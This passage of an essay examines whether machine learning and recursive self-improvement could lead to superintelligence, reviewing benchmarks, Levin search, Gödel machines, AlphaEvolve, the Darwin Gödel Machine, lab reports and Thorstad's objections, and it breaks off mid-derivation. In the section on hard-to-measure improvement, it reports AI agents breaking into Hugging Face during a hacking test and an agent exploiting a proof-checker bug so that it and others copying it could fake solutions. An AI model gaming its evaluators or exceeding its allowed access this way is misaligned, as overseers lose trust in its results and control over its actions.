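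Guessing is a blind search, so it could never produce a large language model. A patternless rule has a 1 in 65,536 chance of getting 16 two-way choices right, and each further example halves that chance. Simplicity bias improves these odds, but Peleg and Hein say the computation guessing requires still grows exponentially, which is why they used so few images. Husfeldt was right that blind search is hopeless. Gradient descent makes it possible to find a network that fits the examples, and simplicity bias explains why such a network is probably a good one.

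### Does the world suit neural networks?

A preference for simple rules helps only if the correct rules are fairly simple. The No Free Lunch theorem averages over all possible problems, nearly all of which have answers with no pattern. Goldblum and colleagues explain this in terms of compression. At most one in 512 strings of zeros and ones can be compressed by even 10 digits, yet real datasets can usually be compressed a great deal.

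They also tested whether the simplicity bias of one kind of network suits very different kinds of data. They took tables of numbers on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per number, and gave the images to a network built for photographs. The network still made good predictions, even though it was designed for images in which neighbouring pixels are related, and in these images they weren't.

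In another experiment, they used short arithmetic formulas to generate sequences of numbers, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, and measured the probability that the language model GPT-3 assigned to each one. The probability fell exponentially as the formulas got more complex, and the bias toward simple sequences was stronger in larger versions of GPT-3. Even an untrained GPT-2 model with random parameters produced repetitive sequences more often than chance would.

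This supports Häggström's view that the library has structure people can use, and it helps explain why one training method works for images, text and tables. It doesn't show that a superintelligent program is simple enough to find in the same way, since predicting airline delays is very different from inventing a new branch of physics.

### How far the search has come

By October 2026, the same kind of search had produced programs that could do difficult intellectual work. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the organisation Epoch AI. According to QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, the best system scored about 5 per cent when the set came out in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the first was on the original 50 problems and the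 second on a corrected set of 43, but the corrections can't plausibly account for most of the rise.

ARC-AGI-3 tests a different ability. The system has to explore unfamiliar interactive puzzles and work out for itself what to do. People can solve all of them. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported a best AI score of about 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March. The foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September with the standard software that connects every model to the puzzles. On the same day, the model scored 99.9 per cent with other software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing its memory. The lower score is the fairer one to compare with other models' scores, and the gap between the two shows how much a model's performance can depend on the software around it.

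AI systems have also produced new work. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), lists a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of which a computer has checked step by step. It also lists a project that moved 500,000 lines of software from one programming language to another in under two weeks. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman says the Navier–Stokes result may have taken as many as 10,000 copies of an AI working together and many millions of dollars' worth of computing. He thinks many of the claimed results are correct, though mathematicians have yet to check them all.

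None of this came from a theory of how minds work. Husfeldt had criticized machine learning for not aiming to model cognition, but that has turned out to be a poor predictor of how capable it could become.

### Can a machine learn more than its teachers know?

The computer scientist Yann LeCun still calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy (2026) reports in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. Even if he is correct, that doesn't prove Husfeldt right, because the alternatives LeCun favours are also neural networks that learn by gradient descent.

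A common reason for doubting language models is that they learn from human writing, so at best they could write like the best humans. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, adds that even this may be too optimistic. Books and papers record ideas only after somebody has put them into words, and they leave out the mental pictures and half-formed thoughts behind them. Einstein told the mathematician Jacques Hadamard that words didn't seem to play any role in how he thought. A model trained on everything Einstein wrote would therefore get very little information about how he arrived at his ideas.

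However, predicting text can require more ability than writing it. Suppose a page shows a large number followed by its two prime factors. The writer may have multiplied the primes to get the number, which is easy. A model that reads the page from left to right has to factor the number to predict the primes, which can be extremely hard. So the loss can reward more ability than the writer needed. But rewarding a model for factoring large numbers doesn't give it a way to do so, and in practice language models mostly predict such factors badly.

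Reinforcement learning is a better answer to the worry about human writing. Developers give a model a problem whose answer a machine can check, such as writing software that has to pass certain tests, and let it make many attempts. Training then adjusts the parameters to make whatever the model did in the successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to know the solution beforehand. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and became better than every human player.

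Reinforcement learning only works if some attempts succeed. In Go, somebody always wins, so even a game between two players who move at random produces a winner to learn from. On a difficult mathematical problem, every attempt may fail. If a model solves the problem once in a thousand attempts, ten thousand attempts will produce about ten successes. If it solves it once in 10^20 attempts, there will be nothing to learn from, and a network with random parameters would be in that position with almost any interesting problem. Training on human writing brought the search to networks that succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to improve them further.

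Genewein and colleagues think that data which AI systems generate for themselves, in simulations and in the real world, may make up for a shortage of good human text. They are less sure about abstract concepts. They discuss an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people form deep concepts because they communicate slowly and must compress what they know. Machines exchange information much faster and may never need to compress it. Training on human writing seems to give models at least some of our concepts, but Genewein and colleagues say it is unclear whether such training is enough.

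### Optimization within a prescribed space

Klainerman's main objection applies to reinforcement learning too. He accepts that optimization can produce unexpected abilities, but only "within a prescribed space of possibilities". AlphaZero became very good at games whose rules people had given it. He asks what loss function would lead to the discovery of calculus, and what gradient leads from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. El Louadi (2025) similarly argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that when programs learn by playing against themselves or by simulated evolution, people still decide what the search may change and what counts as success.

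The history of general relativity gives Klainerman some support. Newton's theory gets Mercury's orbit slightly wrong, so astronomers did have an error to reduce. In 1894, Asaph Hall proposed reducing it by slightly changing the exponent in Newton's law of gravity. Gradient descent on the same formula would have found much the same correction. It would never have arrived at curved space and time, because no exponent turns Newton's formula into Einstein's theory.

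But training only needs to follow a gradient to a program that can make discoveries like Einstein's, and that route may be different from one that leads from Newton's theory to Einstein's. Natural selection also works within a prescribed space, the possible sequences of DNA. It rewarded survival and reproduction, yet it produced brains that could develop theories of gravity. The parameters of a large network allow an enormous variety of programs, including ones that come up with ideas their designers never considered. So the fact that people set the space and the score doesn't rule out new concepts, though it's possible that none of the scores now in use leads to a program as inventive as Einstein.

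Klainerman distinguishes proving theorems from creating theories, which he regards as the heart of mathematics. In the 1820s, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots can solve fifth-degree equations. Évariste Galois then used the symmetries of an equation's solutions to explain why, and his ideas transformed algebra. Solving FrontierMath problems is more like what Abel did. Klainerman expects that people will remain the source of the new ideas AI needs for major improvements for the foreseeable future. He reports that Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicts that AI will be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing conjectures and useful definitions. Klainerman calls this prediction irresponsible. Since two eminent mathematicians disagree so sharply, the results so far probably don't settle the question.

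### Human level and far beyond it

Genewein and colleagues use *AGI* for a system that matches a typical person at most intellectual tasks. By that standard, machine learning has come much closer to human-level AI than any other approach, and may already have reached it. Whether it has depends on which tasks count, since the systems are much better than people at some and worse at others. Either way, it is now hard to call machine learning an unlikely route to human-level intelligence, so if Husfeldt meant his doubt to extend that far, he was wrong.

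But he was writing about superintelligence, for which the evidence is much weaker. By Genewein and colleagues' standard, a superintelligence would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts in virtually every field, with the experts spending ten years on a single problem using the technology of 2010. No system has done this, and a proof or a piece of software that impresses experts meets only a small part of that standard.

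Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop near the human level, at least if you count large groups of AI systems working together. They point out that more computing power lets machines think faster, remember more and run more copies of themselves. That is a good reason to expect such groups to outperform any one person, but it is less clear that more copies would produce better ideas.

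The bigger difficulty is how to score a system that is better than its judges. A computer can check a proof or the result of a game of Go even when no person could have produced it, and machines have surpassed people most in such areas. It can't check in the same way whether a new concept will still be useful in fifty years. People can judge that only slowly and unreliably, so the search gets poor feedback. A program that has learned to solve enough checkable problems may also be good at the others. Simplicity bias gives some reason to hope so, because one general method of reasoning may be simpler than thousands of separate tricks. But nobody has shown that such a method would extend to problems far beyond human ability.

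## Can AI systems find better AI systems?

An intelligence explosion needs a search that improves as the systems it finds take over the searching. Gradient descent doesn't get better at training networks when it produces a good one. People study the new model, decide what to change, and set up the next training run. Computer scientists worked out what an ideal search through programs could guarantee long before anyone had a useful one to run.

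### Levin's universal search

The mathematician Leonid Levin invented a way of searching through all possible programs, in a paper that *The New AI* describes as two pages long. It works on problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as finding the prime factors of a large number. As Hutter (2002) explains in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, the computer runs every program at once but gives shorter programs more of its time. A program *l* bits long gets a share of 2^−*l*, so each extra bit halves the share. Whenever a program produces an answer, the computer checks it, and the search stops at the first correct one. Programs that run forever use only their own small shares, so nobody has to decide when to stop them.

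If some program of *l* bits solves the problem in time *t*, counting the time to check its answer, the search takes at most:

2^*l* × *t*

Suppose a 20-bit program could factor a certain number in one second. Levin search would take at most 2^20 seconds, or about 12 days, even if nobody had ever seen that program. If a bigger number takes the program an hour, the search takes at most 2^20 hours. However large the number is, the search takes at most a fixed multiple of the best program's time.

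The factor is enormous for any program of interest. Twenty bits is less than three of Husfeldt's Lisp characters. For a program as long as his "Hello, world!" example, the factor is 2^161, or about 2.9 × 10^48, and Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, puts the typical factor far above 10^1000. Levin search is still exhaustive search, although it schedules the programs cleverly, so Husfeldt's arithmetic rules it out too. The search also learns nothing from the problems it solves.

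Hutter found a way to reduce the factor to 5. His method spends a tenth of the computer's time looking for proofs that some program solves the problem within a certain time limit, a tenth calculating those limits, and the rest running the program with the lowest limit found so far. Suppose there is an undiscovered method of multiplying large tables of numbers that is much faster than any we know, and a proof that it works. On big enough tables, Hutter's method would take at most about five times as long as the undiscovered one.

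But Hutter's algorithm has to find the proof first, and the number of steps this takes at least doubles with every bit of the proof's length. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, his formula gives more than 10^302 steps. Hutter adds that his theorem doesn't help with poorly specified problems, and "write a superintelligence" is a very poorly specified problem.

### The Gödel machine

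Levin's and Hutter's methods don't change as they run. Schmidhuber designed a machine that could rewrite itself, and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose work on self-reference inspired it.

A Gödel machine starts with two pieces of software. One acts in the world and might be an ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the machine's hardware, its own code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which is a formula for how well the machine is doing. It looks for a new program together with a proof of this statement:

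Switching to the new program now gives higher expected utility than keeping the current code.

The machine switches as soon as it finds such a pair. The new program can replace any part of the old one, including the proof searcher, so the search itself can improve.

Schmidhuber proves that every switch is "globally optimal". Keeping the current code includes continuing to search, so before switching, the machine has to prove that switching now is better than waiting for whatever the searcher might find later. It therefore avoids the mistake of Häggström's hiker, who got stuck on a local peak. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will reach the best program in the library, or that it will ever find anything to switch to.

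The switches can be large or small. Schmidhuber imagines a machine with an empty fridge at eight in the evening, half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to work out the best route, but it may have time to prove that leaving now is better than going hungry. A machine with a hundred years to live might prove that it should spend ten of them building faster hardware. A machine whose only reward came from pressing a lever repeatedly might prove that it should delete its own proof searcher.

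To get this certainty, the machine has to ignore every improvement it can't prove. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, and many others would take too long to prove. This doesn't worry Schmidhuber, who thinks humans can't do much without a proof either. That seems wrong, because programmers improve software every day without proving that their changes help. No testing procedure could certify every real improvement either. Nobody knows how to write axioms that would let us prove that a certain change to a neural network will make it better at physics. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), there was no feasible implementation until capable language models arrived, and the systems people then built dropped the requirement for proof.

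### Wang's walk through programs

In *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, Wang (2018) asked how quickly a self-improving search could reach its target if it could compare programs perfectly. In his model, each program writes other programs with fixed probabilities. The current program writes a candidate, and if the candidate has a better (lower) score, it takes over and writes the next one. A program's score is the average number of steps the search needs to reach the best program from that program.

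Wang gives an example with four programs, of which program 1 is the best:

| Current program | Writes 1 | Writes 2 | Writes 3 | Writes 4 | Average steps to program 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| 2 | 75% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 1.33 |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2.67 |
| 4 | 0% | 58% | 0% | 42% | 3.06 |

Program 3 chooses at random, so on its own it would need four tries on average to write program 1. But half of its tries produce either program 1 or program 2, so one of these turns up after two tries on average. Half the time it is program 2, which then takes over the search and needs 1.33 more tries on average. The average total is therefore 2 + ½ × 1.33, or about 2.67 tries, a third fewer than if program 3 had searched alone.

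The saving grows with the number of programs. Wang simulated sets of up to 2^20 programs, about a million, with randomly chosen probabilities. Each doubling of the set added roughly the same number of steps to the search, whereas it would have doubled the length of a blind search. All 100 runs on one of the largest sets reached the best program.

However, calculating the score requires knowing which program is best, and Wang says the calculation takes longer than checking every program in the set. Since he generated the programs at random, all the structure in his search space came from the score, which already depended on the answer. His model shows that self-improvement could make a search extremely fast, provided that there is a quick method for identifying which programs are better at finding programs. As a practical substitute for the score, Wang suggested giving each program a design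 task and scoring the result.

### Programs that ran out of steam

Self-improvement was one of the topics in the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI got its name. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) reports that every attempt since then had stalled at a disappointingly low level. Two programs by Douglas Lenat, AM and Eurisko, came closest to the kind of learning that researchers wanted, but they stalled too. Some researchers concluded that unlimited self-improvement is impossible for a machine, and called the idea the "bootstrap fallacy".

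Hall reviews several arguments for this conclusion. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI. Humans don't improve themselves exponentially. A program that learns quickly has strong built-in assumptions, which make it narrow, while one with weak assumptions is too slow for sizable problems. He also points out that a system able to build its equal can't necessarily build its superior.

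Hall replies that these arguments generalise from minds and programs that may all be below some threshold. If searches always stopped making progress, evolution should have stopped at single-celled life. The scientific community keeps finding better ways to find things out, with no obvious limit, even though individual scientists are limited. Hall argues that if people can build a machine as intelligent as a scientist, they can build one that works like the scientific community. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks self-improvement is impossible in principle, but it starts from a human-level machine, which Hall had no method for building.

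### AlphaEvolve

Eurisko had to work with what Lenat had written into it. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of code and can suggest changes that a good programmer might try. Google DeepMind built a search around this ability and announced it in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A person writes instructions, a simple starting program, and an evaluator that can score any program for the task.
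2. The system picks programs from its database and puts them into a prompt.
3. A language model reads the prompt and writes changes to the code.
4. The system compiles the changed programs and the evaluator scores them.
5. The best of the correct programs go into the database, and the system returns to the second step.

To avoid filling the database with near-copies of one early success, the system can keep several populations of programs separate, or keep the best program of each kind, such as the best short one.

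One problem it worked on was to find how many balls can touch another ball of the same size at once, in spaces with many dimensions. Nobody knows the maximum for most of these spaces, but a computer can quickly check that the balls in a proposed arrangement don't overlap and count them, so the search can still make progress. According to Wikipedia, the system matched the best known result on 75 per cent of 50 open mathematical problems and improved on it in 20 per cent.

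AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to Google's machines, which recovers about 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. It sped up part of the code that trains Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve uses. Google DeepMind said that this cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. This is a case of an AI system helping to build its successor, though at 1 per cent per generation it would take about 69 generations to halve the training time. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an account of the system one year on, says that critical parts of Google's infrastructure now use its algorithms.

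*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, so the method doesn't depend on anything secret.

But the first of the five steps can take people a long time. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically supplies the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. They often discovered what they had left out only when they saw the results. So while AlphaEvolve searched for a good program, the experts themselves searched for a good description of what it should look for.

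### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves other programs, but its own search procedure stays the same. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that changes its own code. It tests whether a change helps, whereas a Gödel machine would have to prove it. They point out that even an obvious improvement, such as an extra tool, can confuse a model that isn't used to it, so the only way to find out whether a change helps is to try it.

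The system consists of coding agents, each a language model plus ordinary code that gives the model its tools and organises its work. The search began with a single agent that could run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, an existing agent studied the records of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposed a new feature for itself, and wrote it into a copy of its code. The system then tested the copy and archived it if it could still edit code, even when it scored worse than its parent.

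Agents with high scores and few offspring were more likely to become parents, but every agent in the archive had some chance of being chosen. Keeping weaker agents eligible helps the search escape local optima, because a mediocre agent might have a feature that becomes useful only after several more changes.

The score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench, a collection of problems from real software projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways to handle long inputs, and a system for reviewing their own solutions.

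This took only 80 new agents. AutoML-Zero, which made random changes, could try about 10^13 programs in five days. The two systems had very different tasks and starting points, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But they illustrate how much it helps when something that understands code proposes the changes. Such changes are the clever macro-moves that Häggström thought people would make, and a language model can now make some of them.

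Zhang and colleagues assumed that agents that became better at programming would also become better at improving agents, because changing an agent is itself a programming task. To test this, they ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes, instead of its improved descendants. This version did worse than the full system. A version that always built on the latest agent, with no archive, also did worse. This is decent evidence that earlier improvements helped the agents find further ones, at least over 80 rounds.

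However, the agents could change only the code around the language model. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet during the rewriting, stayed the same throughout. The agents also couldn't change the benchmarks or the rules for picking parents, which the researchers chose. Zhang and colleagues say that agents could in principle rewrite the code that trains their model, but left this for later because training is so expensive. For now, the search can find better ways of using a model, but its progress will stop once better tools can get nothing more out of that model.

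El Louadi wrote in November 2025 that every experiment in self-improvement had produced modest gains over one or two cycles and then levelled off. But more than doubling a score is not a modest gain. His claim that people conceived every major change in the design of AI models between 2023 and 2025 is better supported.

### Successors in 2026

Later systems have changed some of the parts that Zhang and colleagues kept fixed. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, changes how the search picks parents. Because an agent that scores well may have poor descendants, the system estimates the quality of an agent's whole line of descent. This estimate is similar to the score in Wang's model, which ranked programs by where they lead. Wang had to calculate that score from a complete map, whereas the Huxley-Gödel Machine bases its estimate on the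 descendants produced so far.

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Hyperagents also makes the procedure for modifying agents editable, and its gains carried over to more than one field. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) describe the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluator can change too. Its evaluators and agents evolve together in separate periods, which keep the evaluation standard from shifting too much.

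Zhang, Yuan and Zhang say that no deployed system has convincingly improved its underlying ability to improve. Most self-improvement loops level off quickly. Models that revise their own answers without outside feedback often make them worse, and even the most sophisticated systems depend on benchmarks that people designed.

The term "recursive self-improvement" has become popular. The bibliography of *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) includes work that applies it to navigating cities, understanding videos and recommending products. Improving at one of these tasks needn't make a system any better at designing AI.

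Genewein and colleagues describe how AI can improve through data as well as code, when a system works hard on some problems and its successor learns from the results. AlphaZero improved this way, without any change to its design. Genewein and colleagues compare this to human culture, which has done far more than genes to make people more capable over the last few thousand years. AI systems might also improve by dividing up their work, much as Einstein could discover general relativity only because other people grew his food. But models that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output tend to get worse, so something has to separate the good results from the bad, as it does when a system changes its code.

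### What the laboratories report

The best-funded searches for better AI take place inside companies, and the figures in the next three paragraphs are the companies' own. Anthropic gives its Claude models code for training a small AI model and measures how much faster they can make the code run. The speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold by April 2026. This task is ideal for a machine because anyone can run the code and time it, so the result doesn't mean that AI research as a whole goes 52 times faster.

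In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, and that human review of this code had become a new bottleneck. In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The figure rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the exact number deserves some caution.

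OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

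These figures measure how much of the work AI does, and AI may do a large share without speeding up research much. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report released with the model in September 2026, found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress attributable to AI. This is compatible with the index. If Claude does 26 per cent of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the research takes 74 per cent as long, so it goes about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, Claude would have to do half the work instantly.

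Some evidence also comes from outside the companies. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same result. Two papers is a tiny sample, and newer models may do better. Still, the failure is informative because it lay in producing research that experts in the subject would accept, rather than in the engineering.

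Two papers from October 2026 propose stricter standards for what counts as recursive self-improvement. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) requires each system in a sequence to help build a successor that needs less work for the next improvement of similar size, or that gets a bigger improvement from the same resources. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise says that a growing role for AI in research is not enough. By this standard, the laboratories have shown that AI is a useful research assistant, but not that each generation makes the next one easier to build. Whether the gains could compound is a further question.

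### Improvement that is hard to measure

These searches have done best where a computer can score an attempt quickly and with little compute. A computer can check whether balls overlap in seconds and time a piece of code in minutes, but testing a new idea about learning may take a training run that lasts for months. If AI can find improvements only where attempts can be scored this easily, it may become superb at a long list of measurable tasks without becoming a superintelligence.

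Schmidhuber had noticed an extreme case in 2003. If the aim is to do well over a whole lifetime, testing one program takes a lifetime, and "afterwards life would be over". Genewein and colleagues call the general difficulty the Evaluation Problem. A search for superintelligence needs feedback that is fast and detailed, covers intelligence in general, and still works when the systems are better than their judges. Nobody knows how to produce such feedback, and Genewein and colleagues think self-improvement might stall or go wrong without it.

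A powerful search is also good at finding faults in its evaluator. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference at which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents picked up the trick and used it to "solve" the remaining problems.

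Some agents at the conference objected, tried to alert the organisers, and started a boycott. The researchers think these whistleblowers could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or call in a human. So AI might help guard its own evaluators, although the guards could also be persuaded or join in the cheating.

AI could also produce new tests as fast as it exhausts the old ones. One system can set problems for another to solve, or two systems can compete, so that the test gets harder as they improve. It is hard to ensure that such a contest rewards general intelligence and not just skill at the contest. Genewein and colleagues suggest using scientific progress as the goal instead, since it is hard to fake and requires many abilities. But discoveries are rare, so the search would get feedback slowly. In much of science, the time it takes for chemicals to react or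 cells to grow would slow it further.

A better reply is that the search can use a score that is easy to compute, even if it doesn't measure intelligence directly. Predicting the next word is a narrow task that is easy to score, and getting better at it gave language models abilities that nobody had scored. An AI that designs training methods could use the same score, testing its ideas on small models and trying only the most promising ones on large models. This makes the objection much weaker for the next few improvements. The reply is less reassuring for later ones, because an idea that works in a small model can fail in a large one, and nobody knows how long better prediction will keep bringing more general ability.

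Human scientists don't have an easy way to measure the quality of research either. They rely on judgement, which is slow and often wrong, and science advances anyway. If an AI could judge research as well as a good scientist, it could also do without a perfect evaluator, and it could work much faster. Kirgis and colleagues' result suggests that the agents they tested couldn't yet judge research that well, but it gives no reason to think machines can't learn to.

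So far, people have automated the search for better programs, including programs that help build AI, once somebody has defined "better". The search no longer has to be blind, because AI systems can propose sensible changes and learn from the scores. People still mostly decide which questions are worth asking and what should count as an answer. Much of Husfeldt's doubt therefore remains, since he never denied that a search can succeed when it has feedback to guide it, and nobody has yet written an evaluator that could guide a search all the way to superintelligence.

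## Does each further improvement get harder to find?

Even if people learn to judge AI systems well enough for the search to keep succeeding, there may be no intelligence explosion, because each improvement may take more work than the last. This objection is milder than Husfeldt's, since someone who makes it can accept that a superintelligent program can be found and dispute only how much work finding it would take.

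### Thorstad's five reasons

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants that AI may approach human intelligence. He gives five reasons to doubt that it would then improve itself at an accelerating rate until it was far more intelligent than us.

It would be extraordinary for growth to keep accelerating while intelligence rose a thousandfold, so Thorstad thinks we should consider this unlikely until somebody produces very good evidence. A commenter on *Summary*, an online digest of the paper, replied that such growth is nothing new, because the world economy's growth has accelerated over the very long run. But long trends can end. Thorstad mentions a 1960 model in which the world's population would become infinite by 2026 if it kept growing as it had. In 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion.

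Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back, so the ones left are the hardest to catch. For every billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, US regulators approved more than forty drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. They found that each doubling took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad expects AIs that do research to face the same problem, because the easiest discoveries come first no matter who makes them.

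Growth can also run into a bottleneck. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the last tenth, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to work that needs human judgement. Such bottlenecks are a good reason to doubt that research would go a million times faster. But the philosopher Toby Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year (*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, 2026).

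Thorstad then turns to physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if too much energy passes through them, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These limits apply mainly to hardware. A machine that improved its software could run the new version on its existing chips, at least until the software was about as good as those chips allowed.

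Thorstad's last reason is that performance grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and he finds it implausible that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

Ord shows that the answer depends on the measure. Elo ratings in chess are logarithmic, so a player who gains 400 points has ten times the odds of beating a given opponent, and one who gains 800 has a hundred times. If a program's rating rises steadily, its odds of winning therefore grow exponentially. Thorstad is right that people who predict an explosion should say what they are measuring, but the ratings don't show that progress in chess has been slow.

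### Bostrom's 18-month doubling

Thorstad also disputes Bostrom's example of runaway growth. Bostrom treats the steady doubling of computer power as a sign that a system gets easier to improve as it gets better. Thorstad replies that the effort behind this doubling was not constant, and that computers did not become twice as intelligent each time the number of transistors doubled.

The eighteenfold rise in research effort weakens the case for an intelligence explosion less than it seems to. The rise is in the research needed for each *doubling*, and each doubling adds twice as many transistors as the one before. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors by about three million, so the research needed for each *added transistor* fell by a factor of more than 160,000. Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort needed per unit of capability. If transistors were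 a fair measure of capability, recalcitrance would have fallen less than he assumed, but still steeply enough for runaway growth.

So Thorstad's case depends on his other point. If each doubling of transistors adds the same amount of intelligence, then the effort per unit of intelligence rose eighteenfold, and a machine that needed ever more effort for each unit would slow down. There is no agreed unit of intelligence, so we can't tell from the history of chips which description is right. But that history does show that Bostrom needed a better argument for falling recalcitrance.

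### Benthall on the limits of software

Sebastian Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, criticizes Bostrom using Bostrom's own equation. He lets recalcitrance grow with the system's intelligence, *I*, just as its effort does:

d*I*/d*t* = (*aI* + *b*) / (*cI* + *k*)

Here *a*, *b*, *c* and *k* are positive constants, and *b* is the help the system gets from people. As *I* grows, *b* and *k* matter less, and the rate approaches *a*/*c*. The system then gains about the same amount every year, however intelligent it already is, so there is no explosion.

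Benthall next asks how a system could get better at prediction, which he regards as part of being intelligent in any field. A program that forecasts the weather, for example, could calculate more accurately, run faster, start from better assumptions, or get better data. Its calculations can't get more accurate once they are perfect, and its hardware limits its speed. Benthall says that it can't intelligently improve its starting assumptions without learning from data. To get better data, it has to interact with the outside world, and he says we can't tell how hard that will be without knowing what the world is like. He concludes that a program that only rewrites its own software will run out of ways to improve.

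This shows that limits exist but not that they are close. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms have cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700. A neural network's structure is also a kind of starting assumption, and researchers have improved it by seeing what works on other problems. Benthall's point about data is stronger, because a machine can't use the results of a drug trial that nobody has run, however good its software is.

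### How much acceleration is enough?

In the discussion under *Summary*, a commenter asked Thorstad why an explosion would have to last more than a few days. Thorstad answered that a brief acceleration in growth would be like that of the world's population between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but not a complete break in history. The commenter thought the break would come as soon as humans were no longer the most intelligent beings.

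They partly disagree about what to call an explosion. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a middle position: the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but self-improvement could still change AI systems quickly enough to matter for safety. This position is much easier to defend than Bostrom's example because it requires only a short burst of progress, which none of Thorstad's five reasons rules out.

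The commenter who mentioned long-run growth answered Thorstad's argument about ideas more directly, pointing out that research can speed up even if every discovery is harder than the last, as long as the amount of research grows faster than the difficulty. The commenter also suggested considering how much research AI systems can do instead of how intelligent they are. If they could do thousands of times as much research as people do now, it would hardly matter whether anyone called them thousands of times more intelligent.

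### Returns to research

Economists have turned this reply into a model. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) treats better AI systems as a larger research workforce.

*Software efficiency* is the amount of AI work that a given set of computers can do. The *returns to research*, *r*, are the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. If AI systems do all the research and the number of computers stays fixed, each doubling of efficiency doubles the research workforce.

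Say that *r* is 2 and that researchers have done 100 units of research so far. Doubling the total to 200 would double efficiency twice. The first of these doublings comes when the total reaches 141, after 41 more units, and the second takes another 59. So the second doubling takes 1.41 times as much research as the first. But twice as many workers are now doing it, so it takes only 0.71 times as long. For any *r*, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, and the workforce has doubled, so:

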